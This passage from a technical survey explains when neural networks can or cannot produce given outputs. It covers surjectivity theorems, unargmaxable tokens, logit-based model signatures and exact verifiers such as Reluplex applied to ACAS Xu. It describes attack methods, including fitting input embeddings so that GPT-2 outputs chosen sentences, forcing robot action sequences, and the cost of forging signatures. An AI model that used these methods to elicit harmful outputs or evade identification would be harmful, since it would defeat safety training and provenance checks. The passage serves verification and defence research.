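| Two layers of weights with LeakyReLU units between them | Almost always if the hidden layer is exactly as wide as the input; not always if it is wider |
| Two layers of weights with ReLU or GeLU units between them | Not always |
| Softmax attention on its own | Not always |
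| Block with the normalisation at the end | No, only normalised vectors |

The proof of the ReLU result, Theorem B.1, is short enough to use as a practical check. A ReLU never outputs a negative number. If all the weights from the ReLU units to an output are positive, the units can't lower that output, so it never falls below its *bias*, the constant that the last layer adds. Suppose a network computes a risk score as 0.2 + 1.5h₁ + 0.3h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are ReLU units. No input can bring the score below 0.2, whatever the earlier layers do. In the small network from the first section, y = h₁ + h₂ can't fall below zero for the same reason.

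Changing positive weights slightly leaves them positive, so the networks with such a floor fill a positive volume of weight settings. The same argument works for GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU that dips to about −0.17, but the floor is lower. With GeLU units, the risk score could not fall below 0.2 − 0.17 × 1.8, or about −0.11. In a large network the check will rarely succeed by chance, since a hundred output weights with random signs have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ of all being positive. It is more likely to succeed where designers force weights to be positive, for instance so that a score rises with each risk factor.

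Jiang and Haghtalab's Theorem 3.4 is too broad. It states that a two-layer network of LeakyReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small fraction instead of replacing them with zero, is almost always surjective if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. This is true when the widths are equal, because each step is almost always invertible. It fails for a network with one input, two hidden units and a leak of 0.1 that computes y = LeakyReLU(x) + LeakyReLU(−x), which equals 0.9|x| and is never negative. Small changes to the weights alter the slopes of this V-shaped graph but leave both arms pointing upwards, so the set of weights that violate the theorem again has positive volume. The paper's appendix acknowledges that its method of proof gives no clean theorem for general networks of this type, and it proves surjectivity under an extra condition that this example violates.

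*Attention* is the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in a sequence. In a language model, each position takes a weighted average of vectors from its own and earlier positions, and a softmax computes the weights. For some settings, a position gives its own vector less weight the larger that vector gets. Take a sequence of two numbers, a₁ and a₂, let position i give position j a weight proportional to exp(−aᵢaⱼ), and average the numbers themselves. The first output is simply a₁. If a₁ = 0, the second output is

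a₂ exp(−a₂²) / (1 + exp(−a₂²)),

which never exceeds about 0.28. The pair of outputs (0, 1) is therefore unreachable. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that such limits persist over a positive volume of weight settings.

*Linear attention*, a faster alternative, drops the softmax, so the attention weights can grow with the input. In the simplest variant, the first output is cubic in the first input. If the input is a single number a, the output is ka³, which takes every real value unless the constant k is zero. Jiang and Haghtalab then choose the remaining inputs one at a time, holding the earlier ones fixed, and prove that an input that gives the desired output almost always exists.

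If the normalisation comes after the addition, as in the original transformer of 2017, the block outputs only normalised vectors. For one simple type of inner function, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that such a block almost always reaches every normalised vector. They do not extend this to a stack of blocks, because the proof requires that a block can receive any vector as input, and each block after the first receives only normalised ones.

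Softmax attention and GeLU layers, the two inner functions of a standard transformer, may each be unable to produce some outputs on their own. A Pre-LayerNorm step containing either one can produce every output, because the residual connection makes the remaining outputs reachable.

### Images and robot movements

Jiang and Haghtalab apply the theorem to *diffusion models*, which generate images by starting from random noise and adding many small corrections. In versions that add no further noise, the starting noise determines the final image. If normalisation keeps each correction bounded, the fixed-point argument applies. They conclude that every image has some starting noise that leads to it, however the model was trained.

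The model may never draw that starting noise in practice. If the input in the tanh example came from a standard bell curve, as each number of the starting noise does, the probability of an input of 9 or more, and so of an output of 4 or more, would be about 10⁻¹⁹. The theorem is therefore more concerning when an attacker can set the noise directly than when the program draws it.

Jiang and Haghtalab's Theorem 4.2 concerns a transformer that other researchers built to control a walking humanoid robot. At each step, the transformer reads all observations and actions so far and outputs the next action. To force a chosen sequence of actions, one picks the first observation so that it produces the first action, then picks each later observation so that it produces the next action given everything before it. Only the newest observation can be chosen at each step, but by Theorem 3.1 some value of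 it will produce the required action. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that almost any sequence of actions has a sequence of inputs that would cause it, and suggest a video clip played to the robot as an example of such inputs.

The video clip example goes beyond what the theorem proves. The theorem allows any vector as an observation, but sensors have limited ranges, and a camera image passes through other processing before it reaches the transformer. Observations also depend on one another. A robot that steps forward will sense that it has moved, so the required sequence of observations may be physically impossible given the robot's own actions. To establish that a real robot could make a harmful movement, a query would need an input set restricted to physically possible observations.

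### Making GPT-2 output a chosen sentence

Jiang and Haghtalab also tested the theorem on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 turns each token of a prompt into an *embedding*, a vector of real numbers, before the first block. Jiang and Haghtalab chose these vectors freely instead of using tokens. GPT-2's output at each position depends only on the vectors up to that position, so they could fit one vector at a time. They started each vector at zero and used 200 steps of gradient descent to bring the output at its position closer to the desired one.

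Jiang and Haghtalab tried 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, which cannot have been in GPT-2's training data, and 25 strings of random words. The longest newspaper sentence had 37 words (38 in another passage of the paper), and the longest random string had 50. The method succeeded on all 45, taking about ten seconds per token. They conclude that in copyright disputes, a model's ability to output a protected sentence is no evidence that it was trained on that sentence if someone has manipulated the inputs in this way.

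GPT-2 produced each word of these sentences at its own position, from its own fitted vector, rather than choosing a word and continuing from it as usual. The success is less surprising than it first sounds, because even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 adjustable numbers per vector, and each vector had to select only one of about 50,000 tokens.

Other researchers have obtained long texts from far fewer vectors. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) fitted a single vector to each text and left the model's weights unchanged. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, and for up to 792 tokens of random words. They counted a length as successful if the model correctly predicted at least 99% of the tokens, given the correct text before each one. *Memory Tokens* (2025) reports that models can also generate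 an exact text from one fitted vector without being shown any of the text.

If a model always picks its most likely token, some texts are unreachable from a single vector, whatever the weights, because there are more possible texts than vectors. Kuratov and colleagues consider a vector of 2,048 numbers stored with 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in all. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so the vector can specify at most 1,931 tokens. Some texts of 1,932 tokens are therefore unreachable, although the argument doesn't identify any of them.

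Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, came closer to the GPT-2 set-up by reading all the tokens from a single pass. They put one fitted vector in the first position and copies of a second fitted vector in the rest. Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens this way. When they filled every position with copies of a single vector, a smaller Llama model failed even on two-token texts.

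They suggest that the model may need a separate vector for its attention to rest on. A simpler explanation is that in Llama models, a vector's position affects how much weight attention gives it, but not what it contributes to the average. If all the input vectors are identical, every position averages identical contributions and ends up with the same output. Copies of one vector therefore can't produce any text with two different tokens, and proving this doesn't require a solver.

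### Existence and the cost of finding the input

Jiang and Haghtalab regard surjectivity as evidence that networks are vulnerable in principle to *adversarial attacks*, inputs designed to cause unwanted behaviour, and as a reason not to rely on safety training alone. They acknowledge that such an input may be infeasible to find, and Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding it. Repeatedly applying F found the input for the output 4, but the same procedure can fail when the sign is reversed, so that g(x) = x + 5 tanh(x). For the output 1, it ends up alternating between about −4 and 6, while the correct input is about 0.17. Other methods find this input quickly in one dimension, but a network's input may have thousands of dimensions.

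They reply that worst-case hardness does not protect against attacks, because an attacker needs to produce only some of the possible harmful outputs. They think the steady supply of jailbreaks suggests that a lack of computing power rarely stops attackers.

A worst-case hardness result would not make a model safe, but this does not show that any particular harmful output is easy to obtain. Known jailbreaks are the attempts that worked, so they show little about outputs nobody has managed to elicit. The GPT-2 experiment is better evidence that the search can be easy, at least for an attacker who can set the embeddings. Even then, success can depend on the starting point. When Mezentsev and Oseledets made 256 texts share one of the two vectors, the best of ten random starts reproduced 99% of tokens on average, compared with 86% for a typical start.

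Most users can only type a prompt, and the prompt's tokens can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible embeddings. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) finds a similar gap deeper inside language models. Altering a model's internal values directly, which is called activation steering, generally puts the model in a state that no prompt produces. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorem does not directly cover attacks through prompts, and they prove that surjectivity over embeddings fails once a model has to continue from its own output. Jailbreaks therefore don't confirm that surjectivity is what makes prompts dangerous.

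The attacker also has to know the output in advance. The function that returns its input unchanged is surjective, but it would output instructions for a weapon only to someone who already had them. A language model's surjectivity therefore does not imply that an attacker can extract unknown information from it. Jiang and Haghtalab consider the risk greater for robots and drones, because an attacker may know which trajectory would cause a crash. They also point out that forcing a language model to begin with a known opening, such as "Sure, the answer is", can lead it to continue with information the attacker did not have. But that continuation depends on what the model has learned, which surjectivity does not measure.

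The theorem settles an unreachability check when the input set contains every possible embedding and the output pattern is a region of the last block's output space. A Pre-LayerNorm transformer can reach any such pattern, so there is no point in trying to prove it unreachable. The question is still open if the input set is bounded or consists of prompts.

The question can also remain open when the output pattern is a token, since the model still has to turn the last block's vector into a choice of token. In the model Jiang and Haghtalab consider, each token has its own output vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the last block's output (the sum of the products of matching entries). A model that always picks the most likely token outputs the one with the highest logit. If a token's vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's vector, the token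 has the highest logit when the last block outputs that same vector, and surjectivity guarantees that some input produces this output. A token that fails this test may still have the highest logit for some other output of the last block, but some tokens cannot have it for any output.

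## Checking the output layer for classes and tokens that can never win

In language models and almost all other classifiers, the output layer gives class i the logit wᵢ · x + bᵢ, where x is the *feature vector* of d numbers from the earlier layers, wᵢ is the class's weight vector and bᵢ is its bias. Language models often have no biases. If no feature vector gives a class the highest logit, no input can make that class win, whatever the earlier layers do. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez call such a class *unargmaxable* in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022). Checking whether a class is unargmaxable requires only the weights of the last layer and takes less computation than any other complete check in this field.

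If a network has at least as many feature dimensions as classes, a class can be unable to win only if the weight vectors line up exactly. But language models have far more tokens than feature dimensions. Llama 3 70B, for example, has 128,256 tokens and 8,192 feature dimensions.

### A class that is an average of its rivals

Consider four classes, two features and no biases. For the feature vector x = (a, b), the logits are as follows.

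| Class | Weight vector | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2a |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | −a + 2b |
| 3 | (−1, −2) | −a − 2b |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first three logits always add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or higher. Class 4 can therefore tie for first place, which happens only at the origin, but it can never win outright. Comparing the classes in pairs would not reveal this, because class 4 beats each of the other classes for some inputs, though never all three at once. For instance, it beats class 1 whenever a is negative.

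The reason is that (0, 0) is the average of the other three weight vectors. Suppose, more generally, that the weight vector of class t is a weighted average of its rivals' vectors,

w_t = λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + …, with every λᵢ at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1.

Without biases, the logit of class t is then the same weighted average of the rivals' logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The set of all such averages of the rivals' vectors is their *convex hull*. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the vectors.

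If w_t lies outside the convex hull of the other classes' weight vectors, a flat boundary separates it from them. A feature vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the side containing w_t, gives class t the highest logit. So without biases, class t can win outright exactly when w_t lies outside this hull.

An unargmaxable token can still appear when a model samples tokens at random, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. In the example, class 4 has a probability of 25% at the origin and less everywhere else. An unargmaxable token is impossible only under *greedy decoding*, which always outputs the token with the highest logit.

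### Biases and the linear programme

A bias can let a class inside the hull win. If class 4 gets a bias of 1, it scores 1 at the origin while its rivals score 0, and it wins everywhere inside the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0.5, 0.75) and (0.5, −0.75). With biases, class t can never win outright if some weighted average of the rivals' weight vectors equals its own and the same average of their biases is at least b_t. Here the only matching average has a bias of 0, which is less than 1, so class 4 can win.

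With thousands of dimensions, finding out whether such an average exists is a job for *linear programming*, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear inequalities. Class t beats rival i when

(wᵢ − w_t) · x + bᵢ − b_t < 0.

There is one such inequality per rival. A solver either finds an x that satisfies all of them or proves that none exists. Grivas and colleagues have the solver look for the largest ball that fits inside the region where class t wins:

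maximise r subject to (wᵢ − w_t) · x + r‖wᵢ − w_t‖ ≤ b_t − bᵢ for every rival i.

If the largest possible r is positive, the centre of the ball is a feature vector for which the class wins, and r measures how much room there is around it. For class 4 with its bias of 1, the largest ball has radius 0.46 and centre (0.04, 0). Without the bias, the right-hand sides are all zero, and adding the three inequalities gives (2 + 2√5)r ≤ 0, so r can't be positive, which proves that class 4 can't win.

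### Winning features that the network never produces

Finding a feature vector for which a class wins does not prove that the class is reachable, because the earlier layers may never produce that vector. Most current language models normalise the feature vector just before the output layer. RMSNorm, a common way to do this, rescales a vector of d numbers to length √d (ignoring the learned scale), which is about 1.41 in two dimensions. In the example, class 4 with its bias of 1 wins only inside the triangle, where every point is within a distance of 1 from the origin. With RMSNorm before the output layer, every feature vector would lie outside the triangle, so class 4 would be unreachable even though the linear programme has found a region where it wins.

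Even this conclusion has an exception, because real normalisation layers add a small constant, often 0.00001, to the average square of the entries before taking the square root. This avoids dividing by zero, but it also makes a vector close to zero come out shorter than 1.41. In the example, class 4 could still win if the vector entering the normalisation were shorter than about 0.0045.

An unargmaxable class is therefore unreachable, but a class that passes the check may be unreachable too. In one common design, however, every token that passes has some sequence of input embeddings that makes it win. This design has a stack of Pre-LayerNorm blocks, followed by RMSNorm and an output layer without biases. As the previous section explained, the blocks can produce any vector, and so any direction, if the user can set the input embeddings freely. RMSNorm changes the vector's length but not its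 direction, and a learned scale without zeros still leaves every direction possible. Because the output layer has no biases, only the direction decides which token wins. There may still be no prompt that makes a given token win, especially if the token was barely trained, as a later section discusses.

### What researchers found in real models

*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) was the first paper to look for this problem in language models. It proved that a word whose vector lies inside the convex hull always has a lower probability than some word on the hull. The paper examined small language models with 50 to 200 dimensions, trained on Wikipedia articles. Computing the hull exactly was too slow above ten dimensions, so the researchers used an approximate method, which classified between 2,009 and 6,155 words per model as interior.

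For one 50-dimensional model, Demeter and colleagues recorded the highest probability each word reached anywhere in the training text. These peaks averaged 0.004% for the top 500 interior words, compared with 44.3% for the top 500 other words.

The counts are less reliable. Demeter and colleagues adjusted the method for each model until it classified at least 1,000 words as interior, and they could compare it with an exact calculation only in ten dimensions or fewer. In their best model, the top interior words reached a maximum probability of 40.0% on average. A word that never wins can't have a probability above 50%, so some of these words can probably win.

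They also argued that biases make no difference in principle, since a bias only multiplies a word's odds against each rival by a constant. A bias does have only this effect, but it can be enough to make a class win, as class 4 shows.

Grivas and colleagues replaced the approximation with the exact linear programme. The programme was too slow to run on every token, so they first tried a quick search that starts with the token's own weight vector as the feature vector. If a rival wins with that vector, the search reflects it across the boundary where the two tie, so the token now beats that rival by as much as it had lost. The search repeats this for up to 2,500 steps, and any tokens still undecided go to the exact programme. In the four-class example without biases, classes 1 to 3 each win at their own weight vectors, so only class 4 would need the programme.

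Grivas and colleagues checked 7 language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and 143 translation models, which took three days on one 12-core desktop processor. None of the language models had an unargmaxable token, and the search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Thirteen of the translation models had between 1 and 184 unargmaxable tokens each. All 13 were among the 32 models from the Helsinki language technology group. The check skipped tokens with digits or punctuation in these 32 models, so they may have more.

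Of the more than 400 different tokens that could never win, 307 were single characters and only two were word stems. One of the stems, "erecti", came mainly from misspellings and rare words in medical texts. A translation model can spell such words with other tokens, so Grivas and colleagues expect little effect on quality. They did not test *beam search*, the usual decoding method in translation. It keeps several partial translations, so it may include a token that never ranks first.

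Some of the verdicts also depend on the range of feature values, which Grivas and colleagues limited to between −100 and 100. This limit would make no difference in a model without biases, because any winning vector could be scaled down to fit, but the Helsinki models have biases. For the Arabic-to-English model, the search failed on only 40 tokens, but the exact programme classified 184 as unargmaxable. Grivas and colleagues also ran the programme on tokens for which the search had found a winning vector outside the limits, and these tokens are the most likely source of the other 144. They could win if larger feature values were allowed.

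Two other Helsinki models were each run on 10 million sentence pairs to test the limits. The most extreme value was −95.4, so the assumed limits held narrowly. A final normalisation layer would guarantee a limit, because no entry of a normalised vector can exceed √d in magnitude before the learned scale and offset are applied.

Retraining can also change the result, so a clean result for one trained model doesn't carry over to the next version. For three Chinese-to-English models that differed only in their random starting weights, the search left 8, 3 and 366 tokens undecided. The exact programme found that all of these tokens could win, but the weight vectors had clearly ended up in very different arrangements.

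### Why large models rarely lose a token

In high-dimensional space, a point is unlikely to be inside the convex hull of the others. With 10,000 classes and random weights, Grivas and colleagues expected no unargmaxable classes beyond about 30 dimensions. Trained weights are not random, and some of the 512-dimensional Helsinki models do have unargmaxable tokens, but later work also suggests that the problem is rare. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that when two more transformer language models were checked with the same code, every word in both could win.

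Two papers reach a similar conclusion from theory. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that two feature dimensions are enough for a model to rank the right token first, provided the weights are well chosen. If the weight vectors are spread around a circle, all of them are corners of the hull, but the four classes above also have two dimensions and one of them can never win. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a random output layer can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens at once. The check is still needed, because training could have left a particular token inside the hull.

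The models in these surveys are small by current standards, but the exact programme still works on larger ones. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar programme to test whether an output layer can rank tokens in a given order. For Olmo 3 8B, with 100,352 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, each query took two to three minutes on a commercial solver. At that speed, checking one important token takes minutes, but checking every token would take about half a year, so the quick search is still essential.

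### Combinations of labels

Impossible outputs are much more common when a classifier can assign several labels at once, such as "beach", "dog" and "sunset" for one photograph. Such a classifier usually assigns every label whose logit is positive. If classes 1 to 3 of the example were labels, a photograph could get any one or two of them. It couldn't get all three, because their logits add up to zero and so can't all be positive. The logits can't all be negative either, which leaves six of the eight combinations.

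The proportion of combinations that are possible falls quickly as the number of labels grows. With 20 labels, 5 features and no biases, at most 10,072 of the 1,048,576 combinations are possible, or about 1%. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) found impossible combinations in three widely used datasets. They also designed an output layer that guarantees that every combination of up to k labels is possible, for a chosen k.

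It is useful to check whether the output layer can produce the label combinations that occur in the real data. Most impossible combinations would never be needed, since few photographs should have 15 of 20 labels. The check takes one linear programme per combination, with one inequality per label.

### Recognising a model by the outputs it cannot produce

The output layer also limits which combinations of logits are possible. In the four-class example without biases, the first three logits add up to zero and the fourth is zero, so the logit vectors fill only a plane in four-dimensional space. In general, d features produce logit vectors that fill at most d dimensions, however many tokens there are. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) uses this limit as a *signature*, a property of the outputs that identifies the model.

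The limit also applies to probabilities, which outsiders usually see instead of logits. In the example, p₁p₂p₃ always equals p₄³. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the four classes break this rule, because p₁p₂p₃ is 0.024 and p₄³ is 0.001. If somebody claims that the model produced these probabilities, they came from a different model, because no input can produce them in this one. The same test can show that a company has replaced the model behind an online service without telling its customers.

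For a real model, the tester first collects d independent outputs, each with the probabilities of all tokens. Every later output from the same model must be a combination of these. Companies rarely disclose d, but the tester can find it by collecting outputs until new ones stop adding dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues spent less than $1,000 using this method to estimate that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had about 4,096 dimensions.

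The test detects only changes to the output layer. If the company retrains only the earlier layers or adds hidden instructions to every prompt, the outputs may change greatly but stay within the same d dimensions. A forger can also collect d outputs and combine them into new ones that pass the test.

The final normalisation makes forgery harder because it fixes the length of the feature vector. The features therefore lie on a sphere, which the output layer stretches into a high-dimensional *ellipsoid*. In the example with features of length 1.41, the logits (1, 0, −1, 0) pass the first test because the first three add up to zero. But they require the feature vector (0.5, 0.25), whose length is only 0.56, so the model can't produce them.

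In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) tested this on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the dimensions of the other models, as a forger would. The outputs were still several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them than to any other. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the version saved just before it.

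To forge these outputs, an attacker would apparently have to work out the ellipsoid, which takes about d²/2 outputs. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting these would cost about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. By a rough extrapolation, fitting an ellipsoid to the 70-billion-parameter model's outputs with their method would take thousands of years, though they have not proved that no shortcut exists. The test also requires access to probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI was the only major company that still provided this access, and only for a few models.

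The 2026 paper by Finlayson and colleagues uses only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. With seven tokens and three features, a random output layer could produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders. With a real vocabulary, the share is so small that a complete ranking from one model is almost certainly impossible for any other. The top token alone can't distinguish models, because nearly every token can win in nearly every model. In a test of one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, ruling out the version of the model trained to follow instructions required the top 2,481 tokens.

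Constructing another output layer that allows the same rankings is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that typical cases might be easier. Like the check for single tokens, the ranking test can prove that a ranking is impossible but not that it is possible, because the output layer may allow a ranking that the rest of the model never produces.

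The test is also extremely sensitive. Pythia 70M, a small research model, produced 100 complete rankings. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, it could not produce any of them. Storing the weights with fewer digits had the same effect, so a company that compressed its model this way to save memory would fail the test even if it had not swapped in a different model.

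## Deciding exactly for networks built from ReLU units

A class that passes the output-layer check may still be unreachable, but if the rest of the network consists of ReLUs, a verifier can determine exactly whether the class is reachable. A ReLU is *active* when its input is positive and *inactive*, with an output of zero, when its input is negative. At exactly zero, either label fits. Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the network linear, because each layer then only multiplies by constants and adds. The condition for a ReLU to be in a given state, such as "its input is at least zero", is a linear inequality.

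If linear inequalities also describe the input set and the output pattern, each combination of ReLU states gives one linear programme. A solution to any of these programmes contains a witness, an allowed input whose output matches the pattern. If none has a solution, no allowed input can produce the pattern. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations, so the search always ends, though it may take far too long.

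### Solving the example by cases

The small network from the first section has two ReLUs, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and outputs y = h₁ + h₂ and z = h₁ − h₂. The question was whether any x in [−1, 1] gives a y of at least 0.9 and a z between −0.5 and 0.5. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so there are four combinations to check.

| h₁ | h₂ | Possible inputs | Outputs | Why the pattern can't occur |
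|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0 | y = z = x | y ≥ 0.9 forces z ≥ 0.9 |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 | y = −x, z = x | y ≥ 0.9 forces z ≤ −0.9 |
| active | active | x = 0 | y = z = 0 | y is too small |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | y = z = 0 | y is too small |

The pattern is therefore unreachable. Gradient ascent from x = 0.4 failed to find the pattern "y at least 0.9 and z at most −0.5", but the second row has solutions for it, such as x = −0.95.

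### The same query as a mixed-integer programme

Going through the combinations one by one is hopeless for larger networks, since 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them. A *mixed-integer programme*, which is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers, leaves the choice of states to a solver. Each ReLU gets a variable d that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the ReLU's input t always lies between −1 and 1, four inequalities make h equal to ReLU(t):

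- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ t
- h ≤ d
- h ≤ t + 1 − d

When d = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give h = t, and the first then gives t ≥ 0. When d = 0, the first and third give h = 0, and the second then gives t ≤ 0. If the bounds on t are instead l ≤ t ≤ u, the last two inequalities become h ≤ ud and h ≤ t − l(1 − d).

The complete programme for the example is to find x, h₁, h₂, d₁ and d₂ such that

```
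h₁ ≥ 0,   h₁ ≥ x,    h₁ ≤ d₁,   h₁ ≤ x + 1 − d₁
h₂ ≥ 0,   h₂ ≥ −x,   h₂ ≤ d₂,   h₂ ≤ −x + 1 − d₂
−1 ≤ x ≤ 1,   d₁ and d₂ are each 0 or 1
h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.9,   −0.5 ≤ h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.5
```

A typical solver first lets d₁ and d₂ take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a *relaxation*, a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and possibly more. If the relaxation had no solution, the pattern would be unreachable. Here it has one, because setting x = 0 and the other four variables to 0.5 gives y = 1 and z = 0. The real network outputs y = 0 at x = 0, so this solution is not a witness, and the solver has to split the problem by fixing d₁.

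- If d₁ = 0, then h₁ = 0, so y = h₂ and z = −h₂. A y of at least 0.9 forces z to be at most −0.9, so there is no solution.
- If d₁ = 1, then h₁ = x. Adding the two upper limits on h₂ gives x + 2h₂ ≤ 1. The output pattern requires x + h₂ ≥ 0.9 and h₂ − x ≥ −0.5, and 1.5 times the first of these plus half the second gives x + 2h₂ ≥ 1.1. Again there is no solution.

The solver has now proved, without fixing d₂, that the pattern is unreachable. In a larger network it continues splitting until every branch has failed or a relaxation has a solution in which every d is 0 or 1. Such a solution contains a witness. This procedure is called *branch and bound*. Each branch that fails early rules out many combinations at once, and tighter bounds on the ReLUs' inputs make branches fail earlier.

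But bounds that are too tight make the result wrong. If the programme used −0.5 and 0.5 instead of −1 and 1, neither h₁ nor h₂ could exceed 0.5. The inequalities would exclude x = 0.95, and the solver would wrongly conclude that y can't reach 0.9. Sälzer and Lange point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that suitable bounds are guaranteed to exist only if the input set is bounded.

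### Early results with a general-purpose solver

Lomuscio and Maganti used this translation in 2017 to check whether a network can ever produce a particular output, "perhaps representing a bug". They proved that the programme has a solution exactly when the output is reachable. They used a single "sufficiently large" constant instead of separate bounds for each ReLU. In two of their queries about the cart and pole, the cart's position had no lower limit, so no constant is large enough for every input. The proof of unreachability therefore can't cover positions arbitrarily far to the left, but a large constant would still cover the whole track.

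They solved the programmes with Gurobi, a commercial solver, on an ordinary desktop processor.

| Task | Layer sizes | Binary variables | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4, 16, 16, 16, 2 | 31–42 | up to 0.04 s |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 2, 50, 190, 3 | 115–118 | 0.02–0.06 s |
| Pendulum | 3, 32, 32, 32, 1 | 41–48 | 0.02–0.65 s |
| Two-link swinging arm | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 152–192 | 0.48–47 s |
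| Reuters news articles | 1000, 512, 46 | 526 | 40 s |
| Handwritten digits, last layers only | 4608, 128, 10 | 128 | 8.5 s |

The cart-and-pole network has 48 ReLUs but needed fewer binary variables, presumably because preprocessing had already settled some of the states. (For the digits, the paper's text gives a time of just over 2 seconds, not 8.5.)

The news and digit queries were easier than one would expect from the layer sizes. Lomuscio and Maganti fixed all but 50 of the news classifier's 1,000 inputs, and in both cases they asked for an output they already knew was reachable. The solver could stop as soon as it found an input that produced that output, whereas proving an output unreachable requires ruling out every branch. The queries about the swinging arm all used the same network, yet the slowest took about a hundred times as long as the fastest.

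### Splitting only when necessary

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that postpones splitting for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes that starts from trial values and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the value the ReLU would compute from the input variable.

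The paper's worked example has the same equations as the output y = h₁ + h₂. (Katz and colleagues describe the output as always identical to the input. With these equations that is true only for inputs of zero or more, but the query allows no others.) The question is whether some x in [0, 1] gives a y between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero, and the algorithm makes these repairs:

1. y is too small, so it becomes 0.5.
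2. y must equal h₁ + h₂, so h₁ becomes 0.5.
3. h₁ is the output of a ReLU whose input is still 0, so that input becomes 0.5.
4. The input to this ReLU must equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The input to the other ReLU must equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its output, h₂, is already 0, as it should be.

All constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a witness, and the algorithm never had to split. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. The algorithm also updates the bounds as it runs, and if they show that a ReLU's input can only be positive, that ReLU must be active. Often, after the algorithm had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active. When a branch leads to a contradiction, the algorithm looks for the split that caused it. If that was the fifth of eight nested splits, the algorithm can undo the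 last three together.

They tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system originally used a table of more than two gigabytes, which engineers had trained 45 networks to replace. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers as input, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

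Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks can never select "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. These 84 proofs took about 11 hours. Reluplex also checked whether the score for "clear of conflict" could exceed a certain threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It proved that the score could not for 41 networks, which took more than four and a half days, and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs needed about 1.5 million splits, or 37,000 per network, a negligible fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

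Two queries produced witnesses that needed different responses. In one network, Reluplex found an input whose advisory was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. In 35 networks, Reluplex found inputs describing distant, slow aircraft for which "clear of conflict" was the worst-scoring advisory. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and Katz and colleagues report that this apparent fault was later judged acceptable.

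Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with Gurobi on eight simple queries with reachable outputs. Reluplex answered all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and did not answer the other five within four hours. Lomuscio and Maganti suggest that their translation into a mixed-integer programme is much more efficient than the one used in this comparison, but they did not have the data to run it on the same queries.

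Reluplex now serves mainly as a historical baseline for speed. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) lists times for the threshold query on the ACAS Xu networks. On the first network, Reluplex took 1,875 seconds, and ReluVal, a verifier that avoids most splits by calculating bounds, took 0.17 seconds.

### Why no method is fast on every network

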